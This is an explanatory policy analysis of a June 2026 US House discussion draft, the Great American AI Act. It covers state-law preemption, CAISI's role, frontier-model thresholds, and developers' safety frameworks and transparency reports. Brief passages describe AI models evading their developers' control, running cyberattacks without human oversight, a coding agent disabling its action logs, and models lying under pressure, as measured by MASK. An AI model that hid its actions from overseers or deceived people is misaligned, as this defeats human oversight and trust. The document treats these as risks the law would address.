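# What the Great American AI Act Draft of June 2026 Would Require of Frontier AI Developers

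## What is the Great American AI Act draft, and where did it come from?

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a proposed United States law that would impose federal safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. It would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws aimed at how companies develop those models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, together with Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California.

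They released a discussion draft. It was written in full statutory language, with section numbers and penalties, but nobody had filed it with the House, so it had no bill number and Congress could not pass it. Members publish such drafts to learn who objects to what before they commit themselves. The sponsors asked experts and the public for comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan told Hendrix, in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that the draft was "an opening bid, not a final answer". On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the same six members introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight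 of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The draft has four titles, outlined in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Title I governs frontier AI (the most capable current models) and includes some provisions on fraud and free speech. Title II covers education and the workforce, Title III covers cybersecurity, and Title IV covers research and international standards.

### The exchange at the centre

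The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states and cities from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This is a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all, as this draft would. In return, federal law would require all developers of frontier models to report on new models and serious incidents, and the largest would also have to publish their safety plans and let in outside auditors. California, New York and Illinois already have laws of this kind, and the draft borrows heavily from them.

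The sponsors argued for a single standard in a joint Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because a model built in one state is used in all fifty, they said, people's protection should not depend on where they live, and companies should not have to comply with dozens of legal regimes. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that the draft is a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who wanted to preempt state laws, agreed to real federal oversight, and Trahan, who wanted oversight, agreed to broad preemption.

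The draft would bar state laws on the development of any AI model, large or small, in return for federal duties that fall only on frontier developers. The bar would begin on the day of enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. The publication and reporting duties, the audits and the bar would all lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so the bar would last three years and the heaviest duties about two.

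Trahan defends the expiry date as a way to make Congress revisit the law. In the interview with Hendrix, she contrasts it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which Congress never had to re-examine. She calculates that a law passed in late 2026 would free the states again in December 2029.

### Training a model and deploying it

The word "development" is important in the draft, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how a company builds a model. Obernolte and Trahan define an AI model as a set of numbers, called weights, that determine a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. In a chatbot, the input is the text so far and the output is a prediction of what comes next.

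Training sets those numbers. The developer starts with roughly random weights, feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Software repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds adjust the same weights through fine-tuning (more training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

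All of this is arithmetic, and the number of additions and multiplications is the usual measure of how large a training run was. The draft draws its line for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the developer's own later training counts towards the total. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with a trillion weights, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, comes out almost exactly at the line. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need some 3,200 years to get there; ten thousand such chips, running flat out, would need a little under four months.

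The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. They can usually train away its safeguards too, which is why the draft treats the theft of weights as a reportable incident.

In the draft, development covers what a developer does with a model before deployment: choosing what to train it for, training it, altering its weights, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available for use. A state law that told companies which tests to run before releasing a model would regulate development, while a law on how landlords may use AI to screen tenants would regulate use, and states could keep it. Trahan made the same distinction when she spoke to Hendrix, leaving housing, hiring, health care and credit to the states, though she admitted that writing it clearly into legislation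 is "genuinely difficult".

The text supports her, because it defines "deploy" in two ways. For the developers' duties, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and lending it to outsiders for testing does not count. For the bar on state laws, the definition mentions no third party and makes no exception for testing. A company that uses a new model only internally has therefore not deployed it under the first definition, but arguably has under the second.

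### How the draft came about

Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws before, with almost nothing federal to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Bullock notes that Obernolte had supported the moratorium. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he signed an executive order to pursue one, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Also that November, a group of House members objected in *Letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (Matsui, 2025) that blocking the states "without any meaningful federal alternative" would deepen the harms people already suffer from AI.

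An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so preemption on this scale needed an act of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Republicans hold, so Obernolte needed Democratic votes.

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, and early in 2026 they introduced a bill on standards, workforce training and deepfakes. The bill did not advance, according to *The Democrat who thinks she can land AI* (2026), and separate talks with Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, also failed. Liccardo called Obernolte "open-minded" but constrained by the Republican side, and later withdrew his support from the proposal Obernolte was expected to make, according to Politico's *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws*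 (2026). MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward* describes Obernolte's own plan at one stage, which was to leave most oversight to the agencies that already regulate each industry. That plan offered little to a Democrat who wanted rules for the AI companies themselves.

Then, on April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them were still unpatched that day, according to members of Congress quoted in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers plead for AI vulnerability disclosure plan*. Trahan gives Mythos as her reason for joining. "After Mythos, I went to work," she wrote in CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI*, an opinion piece published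 while the talks were still unfinished. She pointed out that no federal law governed how companies build or test the most powerful systems, no independent auditor checked their safety claims, and no agency had clear authority to step in.

She and Obernolte were plausible partners in other ways. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that both had served on the AI task force and that both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation. But the talks were a political risk for her. Leading Democrats in the Massachusetts legislature wrote to warn her against any bill that would stop the state from regulating AI. She answered in the Hendrix interview that she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, since preemption without one "is a moratorium". Her negotiating position was close to the objection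 in the Matsui letter.

On June 2, two days before the draft came out, Trump signed an executive order under which the government may examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if developers choose to take part. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the order could still become a foundation for heavier oversight. Even so, the draft went well beyond what the administration had been willing to accept. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements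 on companies.

Despite that scepticism, an alarmed government used export-control powers on June 12 to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock considers the episode the best argument for a statute, because officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and the company got no due process. He may be right that a statute is needed, but the draft would not have given the government the quick way to pull a model that it wanted that week.

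### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The sponsors chose an existing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to run the new regime. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, which is not a regulator. The office began under the Biden administration as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop pointed out in its report on the draft. A future secretary could presumably close it.

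The draft would write CAISI into law. The Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days from enactment to establish it and another three months to appoint a director, whose duties the draft lists in 27 items. Most are research and advice, including guidelines for securing models against attack, evaluations of American and foreign systems, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and studies of the hardware supply chain. The standards are voluntary, and no item would give CAISI the power to demand a model for testing or delay a release.

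CAISI would also license the private organizations that audit large frontier developers, write the rules for these auditors, read their reports, discipline them, and refer cases to the Attorney General. Bullock calls this role "quasi-regulatory" and reads the draft as moving CAISI out of NIST, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* described it as part of NIST. Bullock's reading fits the text better, since the draft requires the Secretary to set up the Center and lists NIST's laboratories among the bodies the director should collaborate with.

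The draft authorizes $100 million a year for this work in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI's appropriation at the time was $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The increase is a bit under sevenfold, though Trahan has called it tenfold. The authorization permits Congress to spend the money but does not provide any, and Trahan told Hendrix that she and Obernolte would still have to secure the appropriations. The draft partly addresses this by letting CAISI charge auditors and large frontier developers fees up to the cost of the regime and spend the proceeds without going back to Congress.

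It could also hire outside the ordinary civil service rules. The Secretary could appoint scientists and engineers directly and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. AI companies pay their researchers far more than that, so the higher ceiling would only narrow the pay gap. The draft would also remove a limit of 15 on similar appointments at NIST.

The timetable looks hard to keep. Large developers would need a licensed auditor within twelve months of enactment, but if the Secretary used all the time allowed, the director would arrive only after about five. That would leave about seven months to propose rules, take public comment, finish the rules, receive applications and grant the first licences. Federal agencies often need longer than that for the rules alone.

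The confidentiality clause is also unclear. No government may regulate a company using information that the company gave CAISI in connection with the director's duties, yet those duties include reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement. The sponsors presumably meant to protect what companies volunteer and leave compulsory reports usable, but the wording does not separate the two.

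Bullock thinks an enlarged CAISI is among the best things in the draft, even though he opposes the draft as written. He argues that advanced AI may need serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the resources to do that work. He adds that it cannot assemble the expertise in a few months once a crisis has begun. He concedes that much depends on the Commerce Department, whose Secretary has generally shown little sympathy for AI safety concerns. Another problem for his argument is that the section establishing CAISI would expire three years after enactment, along with the audits CAISI is supposed to oversee, which could deter specialists from moving to Washington to work there.

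## Which developers would be covered, and what would each owe?

Most companies that only use AI would owe nothing under the draft's frontier provisions. The law firm McGuireWoods tells its clients in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that many organizations may be overestimating how much the proposal matters to their daily operations. A company would owe something only if it had both trained, or begun to train, a model that takes enough computing and earned enough money the year before.

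### The computing test

Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. This definition excludes specialized systems, however large. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would probably not be covered, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. The draft's research title does direct officials to consider testing such models.

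The count is cumulative. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. Running the finished model for customers does not count, because it is not training. The definition does not mention the computing used for failed experiments, or for a large model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. Leaving out the large model's computing could matter, since a small model trained to imitate a large one can acquire much of its ability with relatively little computing.

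The wording is also unclear about whose computing counts. An insurer might download a model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it on its own claims records. The original run counts towards the model's total, so one could argue that the insurer has trained a frontier model. The sponsors are unlikely to have meant this. California avoided the problem by counting only the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, according to the text of its definitions on Counsel Stack.

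### The revenue test

A company that passes the computing test is a frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer if it had more than $500 million. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, including that of the company's affiliates, so a conglomerate could not stay under these thresholds by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

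The draft defines an affiliate as an entity linked to another by control "through an intermediary". The usual formula in American securities law covers both direct control and control through intermediaries. Read literally, the draft's definition excludes a parent company that owns an AI lab directly. That seems unintended, and a court might well interpret the definition to include direct control, but the sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, could fix it with one short amendment.

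Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company's status can lag behind its business. A lab with no revenue in 2027 could launch a popular model in January 2028, earn a billion dollars from it that year, and still have no obligations until January 2029. It would then become a large frontier developer, and the draft gives newcomers no grace period to write a safety plan or find an auditor.

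Nobody has published an official list of the companies that would qualify. As a rough guide, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies twelve companies with published frontier safety policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Publishing a policy does not prove that a company has trained a model above the computing threshold, and some of the smaller companies may not have. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA easily meet the revenue test, so whether they qualify would depend only on how much computing they used to train a model. xAI is also likely to qualify, since Bullock describes it as already publishing a framework to comply with California's similar law.

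Three of the twelve are foreign: Naver (South Korea), G42 (Abu Dhabi) and Cohere (Canada). The draft applies to any "entity" that passes the tests, wherever it is based, so on paper a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek could be a frontier developer too. Applying the law abroad would be harder. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the draft has no clause that does so. The law would probably still cover a foreign company that sells access to American customers. A company that trains a model abroad and posts the weights on a website, with no American office or assets, could ignore the law with little risk of penalty.

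The draft also has no exemption for developers who release their weights openly. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, and it lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that already sold access to a model would therefore have to issue a new transparency report when it published the weights, if the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company like Meta would have to issue transparency reports whether or not it published its weights. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes the draft as exempting open-source developers and startups from this reporting, which is true only of the many that are too small for the requirement to apply.

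### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the safety duties concern catastrophic risk, so its definition determines what a developer has to look for. Obernolte and Trahan mean a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in one of these ways:

- The model gives someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
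- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation. It makes no such exception for state or foreign governments. The definition also covers intangible property, which presumably includes money and data.

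The thresholds are easier to reach than they look. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that state laws require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, while the draft does not. If a model ran 100,000 separate scams on its own and each netted $11,000, the total loss would be $1.1 billion. The draft would require a developer to consider that possibility, but under a single-incident rule the developer could argue that no one scam came near the threshold.

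The requirement that the model act without human oversight narrows the definition considerably. If criminals used a model to find flaws in hospital software and then directed the attack themselves, the attack would fall outside all three categories, however many patients died. This gap is odd because Trahan joined the bill in response to Mythos, a model notable for finding such flaws. The sponsors seem to have noticed the gap, since the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the first category.

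The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many common complaints about AI, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm or a hiring model rejecting older applicants. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that laws of this type were not designed to protect privacy or civil rights.

### The duties at each tier

The draft has two tiers, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains, but much of the coverage described only the $500 million tier. ConductAtlas said that the mandatory requirements apply to "large frontier developers". The sponsors may have contributed to the mistake, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the $500 million figure but omits the $50 million one.

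| Duty | Frontier developer (over $50 million) | Large frontier developer (over $500 million) | When it would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | On enactment |
| Report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | On enactment, though CAISI would have 180 days to open its reporting channel |
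| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Within a year of enactment |
| Hire a licensed auditor for reviews every six months | No | Yes | Within a year of enactment |
| Pay fees to CAISI | No | Yes, if the director sets them | After CAISI makes a rule |
| Give maintainers of critical open-source software access to certain models | No | Yes | Once CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has identified the models and the maintainers |

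The draft's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers applies to employers generally, whatever their revenue and whether or not they train models, so it is not in the table.

The director of CAISI would have to charge auditors fees for applying for and renewing their licences, set to cover the administrative cost. Auditors would presumably pass these fees on to the developers that hire them. The director could also impose the separate charge on auditors and large developers mentioned earlier, which could recover what CAISI spends on its own work as well as on the transparency and audit rules.

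Large developers could end up paying for much more than their own supervision, because CAISI's work includes all its research and advice. The draft has no formula for dividing the cost among them. If ten companies split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The smaller companies would therefore have good reason to press for fees in proportion to size, and they could do so when the director gives the public notice and takes comments, as the draft requires before fees are set.

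An agency that depends on fees from the companies it oversees may become reluctant to upset them. The Food and Drug Administration has faced that criticism since it began charging drug companies in 1992. Still, without fees CAISI might have very little money.

### Access for open-source maintainers

Section 311, in the cybersecurity title, creates a different obligation. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change, and companies build it into many commercial products. The maintainers who look after a package are often a handful of volunteers. An attacker with access to a model that is good at finding flaws has an advantage over a maintainer without one.

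The draft would require each large frontier developer to give eligible maintainers access to its relevant models for cybersecurity purposes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which models are relevant. A relevant model need only have "cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities", and since practically every frontier model can write code, CISA could name almost all of them. It could also name a model that the developer had not released to the public, because the definition does not require deployment.

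To qualify, a maintainer must look after a widely used package that CISA has judged critical. The maintainer must also need more resources or stand to benefit from automated scanning, have the capacity to use the help, and be based in the United States. The location requirement is hard to defend on security grounds. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, lives in Sweden, and American users would gain just as much from a safer curl. CISA could also award eligible maintainers grants for patching and security audits.

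Developers could put "reasonable controls" on maintainers' access. They would need some, since an attacker who stole a maintainer's password could also use the tool to find flaws. But the draft does not specify whether access must be free, how much use a maintainer would get, or what penalty a developer would face for refusing. Its fines apply to the transparency and audit sections. CISA would have 90 days from enactment to write the programme's rules and might settle some of these questions in them, though it could not easily add a penalty. Like the audit requirement, the duty to provide access would lapse after three years.

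### Four companies, and one that owes nothing

Four invented companies show how the tests combine. Alder has trained a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations and earned $3 billion last year. The model is below the computing threshold, so Alder would owe none of the duties in the table, regardless of its revenue. It would still benefit from the bar on state laws.

The other three, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Dogwood earned $2 billion last year and owes everything in the table. Cedar earned $200 million, so it must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Its transparency reports could include little about risk, because the risk section covers assessments made under the developer's frontier AI framework, which Cedar does not have to write. Birch has $3 billion from investors but no revenue, so it owes nothing.

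The main objection to the draft's thresholds concerns companies like Birch. Critics had a real one in mind, Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. It had raised more than $3 billion without a product to sell. Outsiders do not know whether it has trained a model above the threshold, and the draft would not require it to tell anyone.

A lab with $3 billion could pay several times over for the chip time needed to reach the compute threshold, even with no sales. The 3,200 years of chip time required is about 28 million hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $56 million if the chips ran at full speed throughout, or about $140 million at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

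The case for a revenue floor is that it spares organizations that could not easily afford to comply, such as a university consortium or a young startup, and that anyone can check it against a company's accounts. A lab with no customers has deployed nothing, so it would have no transparency report to publish anyway. But the incident duty also covers models that a company uses only internally. If thieves stole Birch's weights, or Birch lost control of its model during testing, the danger would be the same as at Dogwood, but only Dogwood would have to report the incident.

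The bar on state laws would widen the gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws have no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers, so Birch would already have duties in California. The draft would probably stop California from enforcing those duties without adding federal ones, which would reduce oversight of companies like Birch.

The objection seems right, and a simple remedy would be to drop the $50 million floor or to count what a company spends as well as what it earns. The sponsors later did some of both in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has no revenue floor in its lowest tier and combines revenue with AI spending in the two above it. Under the draft's test, the middle tier might have been almost empty, since few companies with revenue between $50 million and $500 million can train a model this large without heavy support from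 investors.

### How the definitions could change

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. More companies will also exceed it as chips get cheaper, perhaps with models that are no longer remarkable.

The draft leaves it largely to Congress to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. By January 1, 2028, and every year after that, the director of CAISI would have to recommend updates. The director would first consult academics, companies, public bodies and the open-source community, and consider whether a company could tell that the law applied to it. The recommendations would take effect only if Congress passed another law. If Congress enacted the draft in late 2026, the director would have to make only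 two rounds of recommendations before the law expired.

The Commerce Department would have limited power to make rules. It could set criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report, and it could specify methods and thresholds for assessing catastrophic risk. It could not change the 10^26 threshold or the revenue figures. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the Secretary as having authority to update "key statutory definitions", which is broader than the authority the draft gives.

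The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have CAISI define covered models by what they can do, with a process for revising the definition regularly. This would tie coverage directly to the danger and make it harder to predict, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance but often cannot know what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. That is a good reason to keep computing power as the first test. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that most laws use it, and predictability may help explain why. A workable compromise would be to let CAISI add a model below the computing threshold once tests had shown it to be dangerous. The draft gives CAISI no such power, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

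## What would developers have to publish about their models and safety plans?

Section 111 of the draft would require two public documents. The frontier AI framework is a company's standing plan for handling catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The transparency report covers one model, and the company publishes it when releasing that model. Large frontier developers would have to publish both documents, and smaller ones only the report.

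### What goes into a framework

The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier AI framework as "technical and organizational protocols to assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risk". The framework must explain how the company carries out ten listed tasks. The most important are setting risk thresholds, testing models against them, and deciding what to do with the results.

A risk threshold is the point, set by the company in advance, at which a model has "a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Suppose Dogwood, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It might set the threshold at outscoring trained virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The framework would then have to explain how Dogwood tests each model against that threshold. A useful explanation would cover whether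 testers first switch off the model's refusals of dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what a model knows, but the draft does not specify this.

If the model crosses the line, Dogwood needs safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. The draft seems to be missing a clause here. It requires developers to explain how they review the results of "such mitigation" before releasing a model, but no item on the list covers applying safeguards. The only earlier mention of mitigation is a reference to best practices. California's law, which the draft follows almost item by item, has a separate item on applying mitigations. The omission probably matters little, because the definition of a framework already includes mitigation, but the sponsors should fix it.

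The framework must also explain how the company uses its test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Internal use deserves its own decision because AI companies use new models for their own coding and research, sometimes long before customers see them. A separate item covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, a coding agent might turn off the logs that record its actions.

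The other items are more administrative:

- securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- using outside parties to assess the risks and test the safeguards
- drawing on national and international standards and on industry best practice
- setting up internal governance to make sure that staff follow the framework
- reviewing the framework, with criteria for when to update it and when a changed model needs a new transparency report

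The draft's wording is a little stricter than California's. Under the state statute, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a developer describes how it "approaches" each task. The draft uses "carries out" instead, which implies that the developer must do all of them, including bringing in outside testers.

### Following the plan, and changing it

A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" would make a company's promises legally binding. If Dogwood's framework said it would not release a model above the virology threshold without a filter, and Dogwood released one anyway, it would be breaking federal law, and the government could seek a fine or a court order.

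Unfortunately, this also rewards vagueness, because a company that writes that it "may" run tests has made no promise it could break, unlike one that promises to run a named test every three months.

Each developer would have to review its framework at least once a year and publish any update it chose to make. The first framework would not be due for a year, so a company that used all the time available would have to complete one review before the day the law expired, when a second would be due.

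A material modification is a significant change in how the company assesses, mitigates or manages risk under the framework. The company must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days after making the change, so a weaker plan could take effect before anyone outside the company had seen it. Dogwood could discover on March 1 that its new model exceeds a threshold, raise the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish the revised plan on April 1. Its transparency report of March 3 would have to include the test results, but until April 1 readers could compare them only with the old plan.

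This worry is plausible. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have recently "backslid on safety commitments". The sponsors could address this by requiring developers to publish a weakened plan before acting on it.

### What goes into a transparency report

A developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It would not have to publish one for a model that only the company itself uses.

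The report must include ten items. Six are basic facts: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text, images or sound), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. The other four are about safety: each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its framework, the results, how much outsiders took part, and any other steps the developer took under the framework.

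The list does not include the model's name, size, or training data. Another part of the draft would have NIST develop a template for documenting AI models that covers the name and training data cutoff date, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Section 111 does not refer to that template.

Until its safety framework fell due, a large developer without one could also spend a year issuing reports that, like Cedar's, contained almost nothing about risk. This would be awkward for the best-known labs, which have already published safety frameworks.

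Companies update their models constantly, so the definition of a substantial modification matters a lot. The draft defines it as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing the model's weights.

This definition covers how the company offers the model but leaves out changes to the model itself. Suppose Dogwood retrains its model on a huge collection of chemistry papers and keeps selling it through the same app under the same name. The model now contains much more information about poisons, but its deployment hasn't changed. The sensible reading is that the retrained model is "new" and therefore needs a report, but the draft never defines "new". The draft also doesn't settle who decides that an assessment is necessary. The developer would decide, using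 the process in its own framework, until the Commerce Department wrote criteria.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer could remove material from either document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would have to say in the same publication what kind of material it had removed and why, and keep the material for five years. The duty to keep it would presumably lapse early, along with the rest of section 111.

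Developers could redact text without prior approval. The trade-secret exception is the easiest to abuse. A list of test questions about nerve agents should stay secret, but a company might also claim secrecy for a score that is only embarrassing. Commerce could set standards for how developers justify redactions, and the licensed auditors would see the unredacted text.

The draft also forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in their transparency reports about a model's catastrophic risks, their management of those risks, or their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is not obvious what this exemption adds, since a developer who knows that a statement is false can hardly make it in good faith. Perhaps the drafters wanted to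 protect honest simplifications, such as a short summary of a complicated test.

The ban on false statements covers only the transparency report, not the framework, blog posts or testimony to Congress. The duty to follow the framework partly fills this gap. A company that promises to encrypt its weights and fails to do so is in breach, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. But frameworks also contain claims about the present, such as how well a model did in an outside test, and section 111 would not clearly punish a company that knew such a claim was false. Other laws against deceptive business practices might. Extending the ban to frameworks would take only a few words, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it.

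### How little can a company publish?

Bullock approves of light-touch disclosure laws, but he points out that a company can comply by covering every required item without telling readers anything meaningful. His example is xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often speaks publicly about the existential risks of superintelligence. Yet xAI complies with California's law by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, written in "cursory and general terms". He thinks California has no realistic way to make the company match its competitors.

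Bullock probably meant the version dated December 30, 2025, in which xAI (2025) sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

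Those are actual numbers, which is more than Bullock's description would lead one to expect. They are still weak thresholds. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each attempt is independent of the others, then someone who tries 20 of them gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a persistent user has a decent chance of succeeding. The MASK condition is even looser, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

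The bigger problem is that the draft requires thresholds for whether a model "has a capability" that could be catastrophic, and neither number measures that. A model capable of explaining exactly how to make a nerve agent could pass the chemistry test by refusing to. Refusals also offer little protection once outsiders have the weights, because they can train the model to stop refusing. A capability threshold would describe something the model can do, such as guiding a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen, and specify the safeguards the company must then add. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds of this kind.

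xAI (2026) issued a new framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, and in several ways it is an improvement. The company now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and has added a category for models that manipulate people. It also promises a security goal that takes account of state-sponsored attackers, whereas in December it claimed only to be secure against "a motivated non-state actor". Much of the new structure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites. This is some evidence that more detailed official guidance produces more detailed frameworks.

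The new version is less specific about thresholds, however, than the old one. The passage on accepting risk mentions "risk tiers" and a "margin of security" but gives no numbers and does not explain what would put a model in one tier or another. In December, xAI named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but in June it wrote of weapons risks only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". The company promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and because it makes that judgment itself, the promise would be hard to break by accident. On thresholds, Bullock's criticism fits the June version better than the one he was probably reading.

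His view of the company has some outside support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and ranked Anthropic first, partly for its "comparatively established safety framework". The index grades companies in six areas, though, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of one document.

A thin framework takes little work to write. METR (2025) released a free template, with sample language and placeholder sections, that draws on the European code and California's law. A company could fill in the blanks and have a document that closely resembles a safety plan, but METR warns that it does not consider the template state-of-the-art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

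### The power to set minimum quality

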